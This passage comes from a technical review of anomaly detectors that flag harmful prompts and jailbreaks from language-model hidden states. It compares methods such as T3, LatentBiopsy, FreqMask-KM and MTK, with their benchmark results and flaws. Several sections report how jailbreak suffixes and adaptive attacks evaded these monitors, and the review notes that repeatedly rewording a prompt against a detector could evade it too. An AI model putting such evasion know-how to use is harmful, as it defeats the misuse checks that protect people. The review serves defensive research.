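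The subtraction can also make detection worse. In their translation experiments, the AUROC of the input scores for legal texts fell from 0.51 with the standard distance to 0.39 with the relative one, so the relative score tended to rank legal texts as more ordinary than in-domain data. The legal texts shared more individual words with the in-domain data than any other test set did.

In misuse detection, the choice of background determines which prompts score high. If the background is web text, a prompt scores high when it is more like web text than like ordinary use. A pasted forum post might score high, while a harmful request phrased as a brief instruction might score low. The method also needs a second covariance matrix, which has the same estimation problems as the first. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that these problems make the relative distance less effective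 in high dimensions.

### Mixtures, nearest neighbours and boundaries

A single mean poorly describes traffic that contains several kinds of request. *Rainproof* (2022) names this as the main drawback of the Mahalanobis distance for text generation, where the hidden features form several clusters. Suppose coding requests center on −5 along one direction and recipe requests on +5. The two are equally common, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is then 0 and the overall standard deviation is 5.1. A prompt at 0 has a distance of zero and looks ordinary, although it lies five standard deviations from the mean of each group.

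A Gaussian mixture model fits several Gaussians at once, each with its own mean, covariance and share of the data. The usual procedure alternates between two steps until the fit stops improving. It works out how likely each Gaussian is to have produced each benign example, then refits each Gaussian with those probabilities as weights. The score of a new vector is the negative logarithm of its total density, summed over the Gaussians:

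s(h) = −log[π₁N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(h; μ_K, Σ_K)]

Here π is the share of the data belonging to each Gaussian. In the example, the prompt at 0 gets a high score. The drawback is that each covariance matrix is estimated from fewer examples. Chen and colleagues warn that using too many clusters makes these estimates unstable. Normalising flows, which are neural networks that learn a density, can replace the Gaussians.

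A nearest-neighbour score assumes nothing about the shape of the benign distribution. The developer stores the benign vectors, and the score is the distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest stored neighbour. With k = 1, one harmful prompt left in the benign data by mistake would give close copies of that prompt low scores. A larger k makes this less likely. Storing 200,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers takes about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and the monitor has to search them for every input.

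High dimension weakens this score too. In Gaussian data with 4,096 equal variances, two random points lie about 90.5 standard deviations apart, and about 99% of pairs lie between 88 and 93. Because all points are roughly the same distance apart, the ranking depends on small differences. Nearest-neighbour methods can also use labels. *SALLIE* (2026), which detects jailbreaks and instructions hidden in a model's input, is supervised because it stores both benign and malicious examples at each layer.

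The one-class support vector machine fits a boundary around the benign data instead of a density. It measures the similarity of two vectors with a function that is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, typically K(x, h) = exp(−‖x − h‖²/w²). Fitting gives each benign example xᵢ a weight aᵢ, and most of the weights turn out to be zero. The examples with non-zero weights lie on the boundary or outside it, and are called support vectors. The score is

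s(h) = ρ − [a₁K(x₁, h) + … + aₙK(xₙ, h)]

where ρ sets the boundary at a score of zero. A vector unlike all the support vectors gets a score close to ρ, the maximum.

The setting ν caps the share of fitting examples that can fall outside the boundary. With ν = 0.05, at most 5% do, but this does not guarantee a 5% false-positive rate on new prompts. The width w matters greatly in high dimensions. If nearly all distances are close to 90, a width of 10 makes nearly every pair look completely dissimilar, and a width of 1,000 makes nearly every pair look almost identical.

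### Trust the Typical: safe prompts in a separate embedding space

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, combine nearest neighbours with a mixture model or a one-class support vector machine. Their detector, T3, applies these methods to the outputs of three embedding models, separate networks that each turn a text into one vector representing its meaning. T3 doesn't use the monitored model's hidden states, so updating that model leaves the prompt scores unchanged, but the operator has to run three more networks.

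T3 scores a batch of new prompts by comparing it with about 40,000 safe reference prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations.

1. It computes a vector for each prompt with each embedding model and scales it to length one.
2. Around every safe prompt it draws a ball that reaches to that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many of them contain it.
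3. Around the new prompt it draws a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch of new prompts. It records whether this ball contains any safe prompt, and what share of the safe prompts it contains.
4. These four statistics from three embedding models make 12 numbers. A mixture or a one-class support vector machine, fitted to the same 12 numbers for safe prompts, produces the anomaly score.

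The table gives results for the support-vector version and for two plain scores on text embeddings. The last column is the false-positive rate with the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful examples.

| Harmful test set | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, nearest neighbours | AUROC, T3 | False-positive rate, T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.0% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 3.5% |
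| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 87.6% |

T3 detects toxic language very well, but it detects most requests for harmful help only moderately or poorly. The mixture version does better on BeaverTails, with an AUROC of 0.73 and a false-positive rate of 78.5%. Offensive posts differ from instructions to an assistant in form as well as content, so T3 may detect toxic language partly by its form.

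Several of the plain scores are well below 0.5, which means that harmful requests looked more ordinary than safe ones. This may be because these test sets consist of short, uniform requests, while the safe collections are varied and contain more outliers. T3 checks only whether the 12 numbers are unusual, so it can flag a prompt for having too many safe neighbours as well as too few. That may explain much of its improvement on AdvBench.

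Half of the statistics depend on the other prompts in the batch. When a test batch contains hundreds of similar harmful prompts, each has close neighbours and therefore a small ball, which will probably contain no safe prompts. A lone harmful prompt in ordinary traffic would have a larger ball that is more likely to contain safe prompts, so T3 could do worse in deployment than in these tests.

The meaning of the false-positive column is also uncertain. Ganguly and colleagues define it as the share of safe prompts flagged at 95% detection. But they report a rate of 4.35% in a test on HILL, a jailbreak that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions, with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts. That rate is 2 out of 46, and no whole number out of 250 gives it. Unless they scored only some of the safe prompts, the figure looks like the share of harmful prompts that the detector missed while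 passing 95% of the safe ones. If the main results use the same convention, T3 caught about 83% of AdvBench at a 5% false-positive rate.

The reference data also limit how well these scores work. When Ganguly and colleagues used preferred responses from a public Anthropic dataset as the safe examples and rejected responses as the harmful ones, AUROC fell to about 0.5. Many of the supposedly safe responses contained profanity, and the paired responses were nearly identical in the embedding space.

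### LatentBiopsy: an angle from 200 safe prompts

LatentBiopsy reduces the monitored model's hidden state to a single angle. Llorente-Saguer (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* that a hidden state's direction carries its meaning, while its length grows from layer to layer for unrelated reasons. The method has five steps.

1. Run 200 safe prompts from Alpaca through the model and keep the hidden state of the last token at one layer.
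2. Find the first principal component of these 200 vectors, the direction in which they vary most. Call it c, with length one.
3. For any prompt with hidden state h, compute the angle θ = arccos(h·c / ‖h‖).
4. Fit a one-dimensional Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, to the 200 safe angles.
5. Score a new prompt by the negative logarithm of its density under that Gaussian, which is (θ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) plus a constant.

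The score is two-sided, so an angle below the safe mean counts as much as one equally far above it. Because it uses only one direction, it doesn't need a covariance matrix or a sum over thousands of dimensions. It takes less than half a millisecond to compute, but it can detect harmful prompts only if they differ from safe ones along c.

Llorente-Saguer tested it on six small models: the base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. An abliterated model no longer refuses, because the direction that drives refusals has been removed from its weights. The harmful prompts were the 520 instructions in AdvBench. The benign ones were 520 further Alpaca prompts and 250 XSTest prompts that sound aggressive but are harmless.

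AUROC ranged from 0.937 to 0.964 against Alpaca and was 1.000 on all six models against XSTest. The abliterated versions did about as well as the instruction-tuned ones, so the score does not seem to depend on the model's ability to refuse. The angles for the two instruction-tuned models, in radians, show where the separation comes from.

| | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean angle, Alpaca | 1.18 | 1.76 |
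| Standard deviation, Alpaca | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Mean angle, AdvBench | 1.80 | 1.32 |
| Standard deviation, AdvBench | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.942 |

Harmful prompts lie about 2.4 benign standard deviations from the benign mean, so some benign prompts are bound to lie farther out. Llorente-Saguer reports precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, at a detection rate of 90%. With equal numbers of harmful and Alpaca prompts, those figures imply that a threshold catching 90% of AdvBench would also have flagged 7% to 13% of Alpaca.

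The harmful angles also vary much less than the benign ones, with a spread of about 0.03 radians against 0.27 in Qwen3.5. It is odd for the anomalies to be more alike than the ordinary data. Llorente-Saguer suggests that AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence template and calls this the main limitation of the experiment.

The two model families also have opposite orientations, with harmful prompts at larger angles than benign ones in Qwen3.5 and at smaller angles in Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer treats this as a difference between the families and as the reason for a two-sided score. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since c and −c describe the same line. Reversing c turns every angle θ into π − θ. The means for Qwen2.5 then become 1.38 for benign prompts and 1.83 for harmful ones, the same order as in Qwen3.5. The opposite orientations may therefore not reflect any difference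 between the models. A two-sided score is still sensible, because a developer without harmful examples cannot know whether their angles will be larger or smaller than those of benign prompts.

### A full stop at the end of the prompt

In a later paper, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the same author (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, while Alpaca prompts almost never do. A classifier that checks only the final punctuation separates the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. LatentBiopsy reads the last token, which in AdvBench would usually be the full stop. This difference in punctuation could account for much of LatentBiopsy's separation of the datasets and for the tight cluster of harmful angles.

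The later experiments removed final punctuation and covered 12 models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They included two scores fitted only on 100 benign prompts: the position along the first principal component, and the angle from the average benign hidden state. Both had an AUROC below 0.78 on every model and caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. A randomly chosen direction had a higher AUROC than the angle score in seven of the 12 models.

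The first principal component of the benign data may have done so badly because it was nearly perpendicular to the direction from the average benign hidden state to the average harmful one. Llorente-Saguer found that direction using labelled examples, and the angle between the two was 82 degrees on average. Movement towards harm would therefore show up along the component at only about a seventh of its size.

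This test differed from LatentBiopsy in that it took the highest value of each coordinate over all tokens instead of reading the last token, measured the angle from a different direction, and used one-sided scores. LatentBiopsy might do better than these scores once the full stops are removed, but its published AUROCs are weak evidence that it detects harmful intent.

The original tests were limited in other ways. All six models came from one developer and had fewer than a billion parameters, while Chen and colleagues have run Mahalanobis distances, mixtures and one-class support vector machines on models with up to 26 billion. The harmful prompts were direct English requests, with no jailbreaks, long conversations or attempts to evade the score. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer by its AUROC on the evaluation prompts, although most layers performed similarly, and did not set a threshold. A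 false-positive rate of 1% on the 520 Alpaca test prompts is about five prompts, so the test set was too small to show whether the score would work at the much lower rates that a public service needs.

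## Scores on sparse features

A signal in a few directions of the hidden state can get lost among its 4,096 numbers. One way to prevent this is to rewrite the hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and score only the few that matter for a given kind of text.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a language model represents each concept as a direction in its hidden states and adds the directions of the concepts that apply to the current text. A model with 4,096 dimensions can represent far more than 4,096 concepts this way if only a few apply at once. But the directions must then overlap, so each coordinate of the hidden state mixes many concepts.

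A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, an encoder turns the hidden state a into 16,384 features z, and a decoder turns the features back into an approximate hidden state â:

z = ReLU(W_E a + b_E)

â = W_D z + b_D

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make this sum as small as possible, averaged over the training data:

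‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₆₃₈₄)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, so training pushes most features to zero. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of 7λ. It also equals 5 times the third direction, which gives a penalty of only 5λ, so training favors the description with one active feature. *Position* (2025) describes another common design, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest features.

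Chen and colleagues train one autoencoder per model, only on benign responses. In the four models for which they report this number, an average response activates between 48 and 227 of the 16,384 features.

### Local sparsity

Sparse features do not always give a better anomaly score than the original hidden states. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They then fitted detectors on the correct behavior alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, counting the active features that had never appeared in the fitting data gave an average AUROC of 0.737. A Mahalanobis distance on the sparse features, ignoring correlations between them, gave 0.729. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the original hidden states gave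 0.741, and a score based on the density of neighboring points gave 0.762. Across tasks and layers, the feature count and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99, so they seemed to detect the same differences.

Chen and colleagues add the idea of local sparsity, that similar inputs share most of their active features. If so, only a small fraction of all features are active anywhere in a neighborhood of similar inputs, and a detector can look for anomalies among those features.

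The idea comes from a study of images, *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025), which trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features. Each image activated 16 of them, and an image's 50 nearest neighbors together activated about 180 different features. A classifier fitted to such a neighborhood needed only about 40 of these 180 to match the accuracy of one that used the full reconstructed vectors.

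For language models, Chen and colleagues grouped benign responses into clusters and, using each cluster's most frequent features, counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance within it. The median was between 17.5 and 40.5 in the five models they measured. These medians are far below 16,384, mostly because the benign data were already simple before clustering. Across all features and all benign responses, 72 components were enough for LLaMA3 8B, 43 for Qwen3 8B and 78 for GPT-oss 20B. Using clusters and their most frequent features reduced these numbers by a factor of about two to four.

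Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how often a detector fitted on n benign examples disagrees with one built from the exact benign distribution. With K clusters of similar size, and at most s of the scored features varying within any cluster, the sampling error in the bound is roughly proportional to √(Ks/n). The total number of features affects only the step that finds the most frequent ones, and the number of examples needed for that step grows logarithmically with it. At 95% confidence, doubling the 16,384 features would raise that number by about 5%. The bound has a separate term for clustering error, which may be large. It also covers only benign data, and they say that local sparsity alone is not enough to determine whether harmful inputs score higher.

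### FreqMask-KM, line by line

The simpler of their two detectors needs no training beyond the autoencoder. Fitting has four steps:

1. Encode. Run each benign response through the model, take the hidden state of the last token and convert it into features z.
2. Cluster. Group the benign feature vectors with k-means, which places a fixed number of centers so that the squared distances from the vectors to their nearest centers are as small as possible in total. The number of clusters is 50, 100 or 200, depending on the model.
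3. Store the centers. The center μ of a cluster is the average feature vector of its members.
4. Keep the most frequent features. Count how often each feature is active across all benign responses, and keep the top k, where k is between 25 and 400.

To score a new response, the detector encodes it, finds the nearest center using all the features, and adds up the differences over the kept features only:

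s = Σ |z_j − μ_j|, for each kept feature j

Suppose there are five features, the nearest center is (4, 1, 0, 0.5, 0), and the detector keeps features 1, 2 and 4. A response with features (4, 3, 0, 0, 6) scores 0 + 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The fifth feature's value of 6 would be the clearest anomaly to a person reading the list, but it adds nothing to the score because the feature is rare in benign text. FreqMask-KM detects unusual strengths in common features, which is the opposite of counting never-seen features, as Johnston and colleagues did.

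Within each cluster, Chen and colleagues compared the features active in most benign responses with those active in most harmful ones. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one list. The median ratio across clusters was at least 0.94 in every model, so harmful responses activated nearly the same features as benign ones, but at different strengths. The comparison included only features that are frequent in benign text, so it could not have revealed a rare feature that marks harm.

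*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach for image classifiers. It compares an image's sparse features with the average features of its predicted class instead of those of a cluster.

### LearnedMask-LoRA

The second detector uses reconstruction error instead of distance from a center. It also clusters the benign feature vectors, then specializes the autoencoder for each cluster.

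1. For each cluster c, it learns a mask m_c that switches features on or off. Training keeps the reconstruction error on that cluster's benign responses low while penalizing the number of features left on.
2. It then fits a small LoRA adjustment to the encoder and decoder, so that they reconstruct this cluster's benign hidden states more accurately.
3. It assigns a new response to the nearest cluster, reconstructs its hidden state a with that cluster's mask, encoder E_c and decoder D_c, and uses the error as the score: s = ‖a − D_c(m_c ⊙ E_c(a))‖. The symbol ⊙ means that the mask multiplies each feature by 0 or 1.

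An autoencoder specialized for one kind of benign text should reconstruct other text badly. This score can also respond to parts of the hidden state that the features do not capture, whereas FreqMask-KM cannot. Fitting takes about an hour on a single graphics processor, compared with about ten minutes for FreqMask-KM.

The LoRA step raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 on four models but lowered it on two, including a fall from 0.919 to 0.818 on GPT-oss 20B. Chen and colleagues left the step out for those two models.

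### The experiment

Chen and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. For each model, the benign data consisted of about 206,000 of its own responses. These came from mathematics and coding problems, exam questions, ordinary instructions, and the harmless parts of the three datasets that supplied the harmful examples, which included the model's refusals of jailbreaks. The team fitted the detectors to 80% of the benign responses and tested them on the remaining 20%.

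The test also used about 314,000 harmful responses per model, of three kinds:

- answers to requests for harmful content, from BeaverTails
- toxic and hateful language, from ToxiGen
- responses to adversarial attacks produced by eight methods, from HarmBench

The table gives the AUROC and, after the slash, the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate, both averaged over the three kinds. The Gaussian mixture, the Mahalanobis distance and the one-class support vector machine use the original hidden states, while the supervised probe uses sparse features.

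| Detector | Ministral 8B | LLaMA3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 0.914 / 67.5% | 0.937 / 45.7% | 0.915 / 42.9% | 0.900 / 53.5% | 0.856 / 26.4% | 0.762 / 28.7% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.896 / 68.5% | 0.912 / 45.0% | 0.917 / 58.1% | 0.919 / 71.9% | 0.904 / 64.2% | 0.794 / 35.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.892 / 45.8% | 0.913 / 40.9% | 0.914 / 45.8% | 0.843 / 42.1% | 0.901 / 64.1% | 0.756 / 26.4% |
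| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 / 66.4% | 0.906 / 38.1% | 0.942 / 63.9% | 0.925 / 72.5% | 0.861 / 62.4% | 0.780 / 34.3% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.829 / 69.4% | 0.841 / 18.5% | 0.885 / 25.2% | 0.850 / 56.7% | 0.886 / 51.2% | 0.756 / 21.7% |
| Supervised probe | 0.993 / 96.4% | 0.972 / 90.5% | 0.993 / 95.7% | 0.990 / 94.8% | 0.983 / 94.2% | 0.982 / 87.6% |

Detectors with similar AUROCs again differed widely in their detection rates. One-class detectors with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.95 caught from 25.2% to 72.5% of harmful responses. On Gemma 4 26B, FreqMask-KM and the Gaussian mixture had almost the same AUROC, but the mixture caught more than twice as many harmful responses. The supervised probe's AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.08 higher than that of the best one-class detector on the five larger models, yet the probe caught 94.3% of harmful responses on average, while no one-class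 detector averaged more than 62%.

The experiment also has no separate calibration set. Chen and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on the same benign test responses they used to measure performance, so the measured rate is 5% by construction.

### How much the sparse features contribute

The new detectors are not clearly better than older scores on the original hidden states. On average across the five larger models, FreqMask-KM caught 47.2% of harmful responses, compared with 47.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. LearnedMask-LoRA caught 61.5%, compared with 60.7% for the Gaussian mixture. LearnedMask-LoRA was the most consistent, within six percentage points of the best one-class detector on every model.

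Chen and colleagues conclude that any successful method must use local sparsity, whether by design or implicitly. That would explain why the older scores do equally well, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a good result from any method would count as support for it.

Comparisons between versions of the method are more informative, but their results are mixed. Scoring only the frequent features, instead of all 16,384, raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss 20B and by 0.090 on Gemma 4 26B, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Excluding the other features probably helped because thousands of them are occasionally active and add noise to the sum, much as irrelevant directions add noise to the Mahalanobis distance.

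FreqMask-KM keeps the same features for every cluster, although local sparsity suggests that each cluster should have its own. When Chen and colleagues chose the most frequent features separately for each cluster, average AUROC on the larger models fell from 0.904 to 0.790. LearnedMask-LoRA, which learns a mask for each cluster, averaged 0.909, but it also uses a different score.

Research on supervised probes gives another reason for caution about sparse features. In a March 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent and tested them on new jailbreaks. Linear probes on the original hidden states were nearly perfect. Probes using about 20 sparse features did well on familiar jailbreaks but distinctly worse on new ones. Linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions showed the same pattern, which suggests that the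 autoencoder had discarded relevant information. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found that simple methods could match several apparent advantages of sparse features. In Chen and colleagues' tests, supervised linear probes did at least as well on sparse features as on the original states, but those tests used the same kinds of harm as the training data.

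### Settings that depend on harmful examples

FreqMask-KM is fitted without harmful examples, but Chen and colleagues chose its number of clusters and kept features by AUROC, which cannot be calculated without them. They tuned the older methods the same way. These choices matter a great deal:

- On Qwen3 8B with 100 clusters, keeping 50 features gave an AUROC of 0.378 and keeping 200 gave 0.915.
- On GPT-oss 20B with 100 clusters, keeping 50 features gave 0.875 and keeping 200 gave 0.748.
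- On Ministral 8B, 50 clusters gave 0.914 and 100 clusters gave 0.768.

A developer who really had no harmful examples could end up with a detector that ranks most harmful responses as more ordinary than benign ones. The published results therefore show how well the method can work when its settings are well chosen.

How well the score detects attacks also depends on the layer. Against the HarmBench attacks on LLaMA3 8B, AUROC was 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.799 at layer 24. Chen and colleagues kept the other settings at the values chosen for layer 25, which may exaggerate the difference.

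Chen and colleagues also tested FreqMask-KM against an attack that adds text to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model stops refusing. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 requests to LLaMA3 8B and on 47 of 50 to Qwen2 1.5B. FreqMask-KM flagged none of them, even though the attack did not optimize for a lower anomaly score. They say they do not claim robustness to attackers who adapt to the detector.

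### Unfamiliar benign text

The benign test responses in the main experiment came from the same datasets as the fitting data. Chen and colleagues also tested the detector on harmless text from two datasets that were new to it. HellaSwag has 10,042 examples, in which the task is to say how an everyday description continues. HH-RLHF-helpful has 43,835 examples, which contain requests for help of the kind that Bai and colleagues collected.

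At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar benign responses, FreqMask-KM flagged between 12.3% and 92.0% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the model. With familiar and unfamiliar benign responses combined, its AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 and was below 0.5, worse than random guessing, on three of the six models.

Chen and colleagues warn that raising the threshold to stop these false alarms could leave an operator worse off than using a well-calibrated supervised classifier. They do not recommend replacing supervised systems with one-class detectors.

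### Why one threshold does not fit every cluster

Part of the problem is that the same distance can be normal in one cluster and unusual in another. Benign responses lie close to the center in clusters of uniform text and far from it in clusters of varied text. The median benign score differs about tenfold between clusters of the same model.

On LLaMA3 8B, the threshold that flags 5% of all familiar benign responses varies widely in its effect across the 98 clusters with at least ten benign responses. It flags no benign responses in 71 of these clusters and more than half of them in seven others.

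Harmful and unfamiliar benign responses also fall into different clusters. Across the six models, two to nine clusters contained half of the harmful responses, and one to three contained half of the unfamiliar benign ones. These two groups of clusters did not overlap in any model. Lowering the scores in the clusters that contain most of the unfamiliar benign text should therefore hide few of the harmful responses.

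### Rescaling the scores

Chen and colleagues give each cluster c its own multiplier and offset:

g = a_c × s + b_c

Suppose benign responses score about 10 and harmful ones about 14 in one cluster, while in another cluster benign responses score about 100 and harmful ones about 140. A threshold of 12 would flag everything in the second cluster, and a threshold of 120 would miss every harmful response in the first. Converting each score s to g = s − 12 in the first cluster and g = 0.1s − 12 in the second puts benign responses at about −2 and harmful ones at about +2 in both, so a single threshold of 0 works. Applying the same positive multiplier and offset to every cluster would not help, because the ranking of the responses would stay the same.

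The multipliers and offsets come from logistic regression, which chooses them so that 1/(1 + e^(−g)) is close to 1 for labelled harmful responses and close to 0 for labelled benign ones. Because many clusters have few labelled examples, the fit penalizes differences from a pair (a₀, b₀) estimated from all clusters together. A cluster with no labelled examples uses that pair. The multiplier can be negative, which reverses the score in clusters where harmful responses lie closer to the center than benign ones.

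The labelled sample contained 1% of the harmful responses (about 3,100 per model) and 1% of the unfamiliar benign ones (about 540 per model). It also contained half of the familiar benign responses, since these are easy to collect. The table shows FreqMask-KM before and after rescaling, with the threshold set each time to flag 5% of familiar benign responses.

| Model | Unfamiliar benign flagged, before | Unfamiliar benign flagged, after | Harmful detected, before | Harmful detected, after |
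|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 84.0% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 4.1% | 29.5% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

LearnedMask-LoRA did better still after rescaling, detecting 83.7% to 98.1% of harmful responses and flagging at most 0.7% of the unfamiliar benign ones. The supervised probe detected 80.0% to 94.7% in the same test. Even a sample with about ten labelled harmful responses raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892.

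The detection rates before rescaling are far below those in the main experiment, although the threshold should be the same. The main experiment gave the three kinds of harm equal weight, whereas this one pooled all the harmful responses, so kinds with more responses count for more. That difference does not easily explain the result for Qwen3 8B, whose detection rate was 42.9% in the main experiment and 0.0% here. If detection before rescaling was unusually poor in this test, the table exaggerates how much rescaling helps.

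A detector corrected in this way is no longer purely one-class, because it has learned from labelled harmful examples. Some of its accuracy may come from learning which clusters are harmful. One cluster on LLaMA3 8B contained 60,372 harmful responses and only 510 familiar benign ones, so a large offset for that cluster would catch most of the harmful ones whatever their distance from the center. The correction may also make the detector worse at noticing kinds of harm that nobody has labelled, because a new kind of misuse could fall into a cluster where the labelled examples were benign, and rescaling would then lower its score. Chen and colleagues did not test this, since they drew the labelled sample at random from the same kinds of harm and the same two unfamiliar benign datasets that they used for evaluation.

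## Scores based on changes across layers or on a comparison with another model

Most distance, density and sparse-feature scores use a prompt's hidden state at one layer of one model. A monitor can instead measure how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, or how much it differs from the hidden state of a second model that reads the same prompt.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

A jailbreak usually wraps a harmful request in other text. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called MTK. The researchers expect a jailbreak's hidden state to lie near those of plain harmful requests at some layers and near those of benign prompts at others. A benign prompt's hidden state should stay near those of other benign prompts at every layer. MTK works in four steps.

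1. It runs 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts through the model and stores the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
2. For a new prompt, it sorts all 1,600 reference prompts at each layer by their distance from the new one.
3. It finds the ten nearest benign prompts in that order and averages their ranks. A model with 32 layers gives 32 averages.
4. An isolation forest, fitted to the averages of benign prompts, turns the 32 numbers into an anomaly score.

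If the ten nearest reference prompts at a layer are all benign, their ranks are 1 to 10 and average 5.5, the lowest possible value. If the 20 nearest are malicious and the next ten are benign, the benign prompts' ranks are 21 to 30 and average 25.5.

An isolation forest consists of many trees. In each tree, one of the 32 numbers and a cut-off are chosen at random to split the benign examples into two groups, and each group is then split again in the same way. An unusual set of numbers tends to end up alone after a few splits, so a lower average number of splits gives a higher anomaly score. The forest does not use the order of the layers, so shuffling them in the same way for every prompt would not affect how well it works. Despite its name, MTK therefore detects unusual ranks at particular layers and does not directly measure movement between them.

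MTK needs no jailbreak examples, but it is not strictly a one-class detector because its ranks depend on the malicious reference prompts. Without them, every prompt would have an average rank of 5.5 at every layer.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten kinds of jailbreak. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.923 to 0.953 across the models, and on every model it was higher than that of each of the seven other detectors they tried. They also report detection rates for GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request.

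| False-positive rate | GCG prompts detected |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 2.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 95% |

The first row is unreliable, because each test used 500 benign prompts and 0.1% of 500 is half a prompt.

The test data also overlap with the reference data. Zhang and colleagues built the jailbreaks from AdvBench requests, and 100 of the 800 malicious reference prompts came from AdvBench too. This overlap may have raised the results, but it cannot account for all of them. When the malicious reference prompts came only from another collection, SafeRLHF, AUROC on Llama-2-7B was still between 0.818 and 0.929, depending on the benign prompts.

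The choice of settings may also have helped. In a comparison on three of the jailbreaks, the isolation forest had an average AUROC of 0.938, against 0.878 for a one-class support vector machine and 0.814 for a detector based on principal components. AUROC was 0.838 with 200 reference prompts of each kind, 0.938 with 800 and 0.912 with 1,200. The main experiment used the best-scoring setting from each comparison. If the team chose those settings because of their scores, the main results are somewhat optimistic.

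MTK flagged 2% of hard benign prompts at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary ones. But the hard prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied 200 of the 800 benign reference prompts, and the team had removed the OR-Bench prompts that the model refused. Prompts from a collection not used in the reference set would be a stricter test.

The team also tried attacks designed to evade MTK. GCG uses gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change a score, but MTK relies on ranks, which change in jumps and have no useful gradient. The attacks therefore optimised a substitute for MTK's score, such as how closely the hidden states resembled those of the benign reference prompts rather than the malicious ones. By the team's estimate, at most 19% of attempts on Llama-2-7B both jailbroke the model and escaped detection. Attacks tailored to four other detectors did so 60% of the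 time on average. An attacker who could query the detector might also evade it without gradients, by rewording a prompt many times and keeping the versions with the lowest scores.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Another way to use all the layers is to look at what each one adds to the residual stream. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, propose a monitor, LCF, that does this with about 200 benign examples and no harmful ones. At the last prompt token, the change between neighboring layers is

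δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ

LCF scores this change by its distance from the benign average, measuring each coordinate j in units of its benign standard deviation:

s_ℓ = √[sum over j of ((δ_ℓj − μ_ℓj) / σ_ℓj)²]

This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates, so it does not need a large covariance matrix for each layer.

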